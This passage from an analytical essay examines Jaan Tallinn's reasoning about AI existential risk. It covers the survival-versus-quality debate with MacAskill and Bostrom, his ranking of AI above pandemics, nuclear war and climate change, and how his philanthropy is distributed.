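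Tallinn has some sympathy with the premises. In 2021 he admired a story in which superintelligences work out shared norms, and thought it made moral realism more plausible. But he rejects the idea that such norms could make a future good when humans would find it horrible. His Soviet example also illustrates a practical problem. Nobody knows what the host wants, so anyone can claim its authority for nearly anything. Bostrom suggests keeping options open until we know more, and thinks a superintelligence would be better at finding out.

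Tallinn and Bostrom are further apart on delaying superintelligence. Bostrom thinks the host would probably want us to build it and would dislike anything that made it much more likely that we never do. He is relaxed about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures, since competitors would soon catch up. A global six-month moratorium worries him more, because public hostility could harden and the enforcing agencies could grow. He also says that the host may prefer us to solve alignment first if waiting does not much increase the risk of never building superintelligence, so Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* oversimplifies a little when it takes his draft as a sign that he is warming to building it fast. Tallinn told Manifold that the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 was not feasible without government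 intervention, which makes it close to the kind of pause that worries Bostrom.

### Survival against quality

Most of Tallinn's public effort goes into making sure that people survive. MacAskill thinks this leaves out the larger part of the problem. He treats the expected value of the future as a product:

expected value = chance of survival × quality of the future if we survive

Quality here means value as a share of the best feasible future, and "survival" means avoiding any outcome that locks in a value close to zero. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival this century and a quality of less than 10%. If quality is 10%, the future has an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while making quality perfect would add 0.72, 36 times as much.

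Tallinn is more pessimistic about survival. If the chance of survival were 20%, the future would be worth 0.02. Perfect survival would add 0.08 and perfect quality would add 0.18, so the ratio between the two gains falls to 2.25. This case is only an illustration, because his "80% doomed" estimate applied to a world without his work and he has given no figure for quality.

| Chance of survival | Quality | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
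|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The last row, also an illustration, shows how much the comparison depends on the quality of the future if we survive. In this model, survival is the bigger problem only when the chance of surviving is lower than the expected quality of the survivors' future. Someone who thinks survivors would probably build a fairly good world can therefore put survival first. MacAskill thinks that would be a mistake, because a world like ours without its worst faults, which many people would call utopia, may be worth very little compared with the best we could achieve.

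Nobody can perfect either factor, so it also matters which one people can change. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essays estimates that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. A company can pay for alignment research alone, but giving AIs rights or dividing up space would take laws and probably treaties. Work on quality might also take years to have an effect. Tallinn said in April 2026 that dangerous AI was probably years away, not decades, so much of that work could come too late.

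Forethought also argues against putting survival first because the worlds that need saving may be worse worlds. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. If you prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance you are in the badly run world, and the future you have saved has an expected quality of 1.9% instead of 10%. The argument is much weaker if the risk is high in both worlds. With risks of 62% and 98%, which average 80%, the expected quality falls only to about 8%.

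The model also leaves out some of what Tallinn cares about most. It excludes everything that happens before 2100, including the deaths of people now alive, whereas his main concern in 2026 was that people will not live very long. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. A future run by AIs that have found the right moral view can also score nearly perfectly on MacAskill's scale, but Tallinn would first ask whether it was good for humans.

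Tallinn and MacAskill give more similar practical advice than one would expect from the numbers. MacAskill wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, rather than commit to a particular utopia. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make big decisions carefully, with most options still open. To keep those options open, he suggests, among other things, slowing the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow once AI improves itself. The kind of slowdown Tallinn hopes for could therefore improve both humanity's chance of survival and the quality of its future, unless the slowdown became permanent and the best futures required AI that nobody had built.

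## Why he puts AI ahead of other causes

Tallinn compares causes with three tests that he takes from effective altruism: how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much good extra effort would do) and how neglected it is. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that AI risk scores much higher on these tests than any other risk. He then ranked AI first among the existential risks that worried him most, followed by synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns". He put AI first because he thought it could end humanity within 10 to 50 years, and that getting it right would make every other risk easier to manage.

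### Why the other risks rank lower

Engineered pathogens frighten Tallinn because people could deliberately design something to be deadly, whereas evolution destroys species only by accident. He had not heard a good argument that designing such a pathogen was impossible, though he said he knew much less about biology than about computers and would defer to experts. In 2018 he had called AI and synthetic biology a close race, since pathogens are cheap and easy to use for destruction. But a pathogen cannot plan, so people can use their intelligence to control it, and that may not work against AI. However, the people who release a pathogen can plan, and they might have AI to help them.

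He keeps third place open for a danger nobody has thought of yet. The ideas of AI and synthetic biology are both less than a century old, so the next hundred years could easily produce another. Perry doubted that anything so destructive would be cheap to make, because people tend to find the easy inventions first. Tallinn replied that each technology makes others possible. A quantum computer, for example, is barely possible now and was impossible 200 years ago. He also thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build and that no single one can blow up the planet, since nobody could be sure of either in the 1930s.

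By his account, nuclear weapons were a clear existential danger for about a decade, until the first test showed that the planet would survive a detonation. He now expects a nuclear war to leave enough people to rebuild civilisation. He still took the threat seriously, since he was speaking from the city of Tallinn, which he thought was probably high on the target lists. He considered climate change "very plausibly" an existential risk, but probably not one for the next 50 years.

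For nuclear war, Tallinn relied on his memory of Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which he thought put the existential risk at around 1% or less. Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is about 1 in 1,000, which supports Tallinn's argument even more.

| Risk | Tallinn's rank in 2021 | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2 | 1 in 30 |
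| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3 | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | Not in the top three | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Not in the top three | 1 in 1,000 |

Tallinn and Ord rank the risks in the same order, but this is weak confirmation because Tallinn was partly deferring to Ord. Ord also warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could put engineered pandemics above AI, but nuclear war would still be about eleven times less likely than an AI catastrophe to end humanity's prospects. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen, but the increase was not nearly large enough to close the gap with AI.

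Tallinn has come to expect human-level AI sooner. In 2019 his median date for it was in the 2040s, assuming no other disaster came first, according to Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. By 2026 he was talking about years rather than decades. He suggested to Palladium that humanity's remaining time might be better measured in processor cycles than in years, since every additional chip would use it up faster.

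### "The only meta technology"

Tallinn calls AI "the only meta technology". He argues that if people get AI right, they can fix the dangers of other technologies, but if they fix only synthetic biology, they still have AI to deal with.

The last part is true of any two risks. A world that never built powerful AI would still have to deal with engineered pathogens. AI is special only if people build it, it turns out to be safe, and they use it against the other dangers. A permanent ban would remove the risk from AI but also give up most of this help. The meta technology argument therefore supports building AI safely, but it is a poor reason for the moratorium that Tallinn wanted by December 2026 unless the moratorium is a step towards building safe AI later.

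Safe AI would also have to arrive before one of the other disasters did. It would have to do more than obey its owner, because an obedient AI could design a vaccine for one person and a pathogen for another. Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that the job is to make these systems care about the rest of civilisation, which would rule out designing the pathogen. But most of what companies call alignment today is closer to making a system follow its developer's rules, and those rules could be bad.

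Tallinn's case for putting AI first depends less on the meta technology argument than his emphasis on it suggests. If AI and engineered pandemics were the only existential risks, they were independent, and Ord's figures were right, humanity's chance of getting through the century would be 90% × 96.7%, or about 87%. Eliminating the pandemic risk would raise this to 90%. Eliminating the AI risk would raise it to 96.7%, and if safe AI then halved the pandemic risk, to 98.3%. Nearly ten percentage points of that gain come from removing the danger of AI, and fewer than two from using AI to reduce the pandemic risk. Tallinn could therefore drop the argument and still put AI first, though someone who thought AI was only about as dangerous as pandemics would need it much more.

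### Can anyone do much about it?

Tallinn did not explain in 2021 how AI scored on each of the three tests. His best evidence that AI safety is neglected came in April 2026, when he estimated on Manifold that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, much of which goes into training more capable models, and less than $1 billion on safety. This compares two kinds of spending on AI, but to rank causes he would need to compare AI safety with work on other risks. AI safety is certainly neglected compared with climate change, since the world invests well over $1 trillion a year in clean energy. It may not be neglected compared with preventing nuclear war, which gets very little money from charitable donors.

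It is harder still to argue that the problem is tractable, because he expects AI soon, which makes it urgent but also harder to do anything about. He told Palladium that if AI was ten years away, it was "pretty much hopeless" to get governments up to speed, but that with 50 or 70 years, slow reform of institutions could be very valuable. By 2026 he was trying anyway. Attempts to shape regulation had not gone far with the US administration, so he was turning to building popular demand for rules. He took heart that society had decided against human cloning, although companies could probably have made it profitable, and that an enormous effort had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He admitted that cloning was in some ways an easier case.

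His doubt about whether safety work helps or harms ("sign uncertainties are everywhere", he wrote on Manifold) could change the ranking. Suppose a safety grant has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of that of a grant certain to help. On Ord's figures, AI is only three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, so an otherwise comparable grant that reliably made pandemics less likely would be better. Biosecurity work can also backfire, since research on how to stop a dangerous pathogen can teach people how to make one. If the pandemic grant had more than a 20% chance of backfiring in the same way, the AI grant would be better.

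Tallinn has responded by looking for different work on AI rather than a different cause. He thinks safety researchers have fallen behind AI companies technically and should focus more on helping society through the next few years. They would need a broader range of people for that, because those who chose to worry early on about an abstract danger were not very typical.

Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that AI companies would get money from someone else if he didn't invest, so he tries to displace investors who are obliged to maximise profit. Small stakes have also let him hang around in the companies' kitchens and talk to engineers about the dangers. This is a reasonable defence of joining a funding round that would have filled without him. It is less convincing for Anthropic, where he led the first round, because a lead investor often makes it easier to attract others.

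### Where his money goes

In 2018 Tallinn said he should start giving faster. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive human-level AI, in which case there was no point in having as much money as possible on the day money became meaningless. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) committed him to giving from 2020 to 2024, with the amount tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he owed $42 million, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, $2,100. According to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), his donations that year funded $51 million of grants, plus $2 million of administration and software. He made over $4 million of grants in the first quarter of 2025.

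A reader asked whether Tallinn had a plan for giving away the rest of his money, given his timelines. He said no, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". He had written in the overview that grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, were "getting ridiculously contested", so he seems to have plenty of applicants but too few projects he can be confident in.

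The fund chooses grants by a method that Tallinn helped develop. Several recommenders each estimate how much good another dollar would do for every applicant, at each level of funding. They argue about the estimates and revise them. Tallinn reads the arguments and scores the recommenders in the same way. Software then simulates giving out the money $1,000 at a time. Each portion goes to the recommender whose next choice Tallinn values most, then to the applicant that recommender values most. The results therefore reflect other people's priorities as well as his own, though he picks whom to trust and in 2025 could make some final adjustments.

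Tallinn had pledged at least $10 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The final recommendations came to $34.33 million, including about $9.7 million that he would pay only if other donors gave too, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* reports that its first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million. An outside analyst sorted the 89 organisations in the 2025 round by cause in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

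| Cause | Estimated funding in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7.5% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% |

Some organisations work on several causes, so these figures are midpoints between a low and a high estimate, but even the low estimate for AI is 82%. The analyst had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied, with more for nuclear risk and for general resilience to disasters. In 2025, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how survivors could eat after a nuclear winter, was recommended for $30,000, while the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast that Tallinn admires, was recommended for just over $2 million.

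The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to support a broader range of causes in 2026. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million of Tallinn's money, with a tenth going to each of three new themes: climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The self-enhancement theme is partly about AI, since the fund presents more intelligent humans as a way to keep pace with it. But climate projects can range from carbon capture to restoring ecosystems, and don't have to involve AI.

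### Climate change and present harms

That round is a partial answer to the philosopher Émile Torres's charge that longtermism belittles climate change. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions but let civilisation recover could look minor next to trillions of possible future people. Torres cites a 2020 interview in which Tallinn told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it ran out of control.

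The charge fits that remark better than it fits Tallinn's ranking. Asking whether a disaster is existential ranks all other disasters lower, however many people they kill. But when he explained his ranking to the Future of Life Institute a few months later, his reason was timing. He said that climate change would probably not threaten humanity's existence for at least 50 years, that AI might do so much sooner, and that safe AI would help with the climate. Someone who had never thought about the far future could accept that argument. The argument might still be wrong, because emissions now will cause warming for centuries and a solution from AI may never come.

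Researchers who study the harms of existing AI have a different complaint. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded that its open letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They blamed longtermism for this. If politicians and donors focus on the fear of extinction, they may be slower to help people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a job or a loan.

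Two years earlier, Tallinn had called for the two camps to stop fighting, having watched the same quarrel on the European Commission's expert group. He proposed that they divide the work, and he also sees their subjects as connected. He told the Future of Life Institute that the harm done by social media algorithms was a very early example of the alignment problem, and that it would get "way, way worse".

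Most, but not all, of his money has gone to one side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a fairness track, whose recommenders supported a $170,000 grant to a responsible AI lab at Cornell University. They recommended $1.8 million in all, slightly less than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. A parallel freedom track had the same expected budget, but its recommendations totaled $13.99 million.

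On Manifold, Tallinn rejected the idea of campaigning on more familiar problems, such as job losses, as an indirect way to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought people should say what they are actually worried about, though he admitted that the other problems need attention too. Saying so openly is more honest, and it means he and his critics will keep competing for some of the same attention.

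### Counting only people alive now

Tallinn's main concern in 2026 was that people "will not live very long now". On Manifold, he also mentioned worrying about his own children and said that it was not a great time to be a child. Neither concern requires a view about people who might live in a million years.

AI risk is still enormous even counting only people alive today. There are about 8 billion people, so a 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths. Even a 1% chance means 80 million, more than die of all causes in a year.

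Nuclear war moves much closer to AI on this count. A 5% chance this century of a war that kills half of humanity would amount to 200 million expected deaths, a quarter of the figure for AI. Ord, by contrast, estimates that nuclear war is a hundred times less likely than AI to be an existential catastrophe. His gap is wider because he counts only the chance that a war permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and leaves out wars from which people recover. Pandemics that kill billions but leave survivors would also move closer to AI for the same reason.

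To justify ranking such disasters far below AI, Tallinn needs a reason beyond the deaths themselves. The loss of future generations would be one, as in Parfit's comparison, and Tallinn's own idea that extinction lets down our ancestors would be another. He doesn't need such a reason for climate change, which he ranks low because it is slow. People who care only about the living have even less reason to worry about damage in the 22nd century.

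Future people matter most in deciding whether to delay AI. Bostrom estimates that one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of 10 million years. Counting only people alive today, one percentage point is worth 80 million lives. About 60 million people die each year, so if safe AI ended death as soon as it arrived, a 16-month delay would cancel that benefit. No technology would work that fast, and Tallinn would keep existing AI tools in use during a moratorium, so the real break-even point is later. But even on the assumption least favourable to him, a ten-year halt would be worth it for people alive today if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. That is a small part of the roughly 80% chance of doom he thinks the world would face without his efforts.
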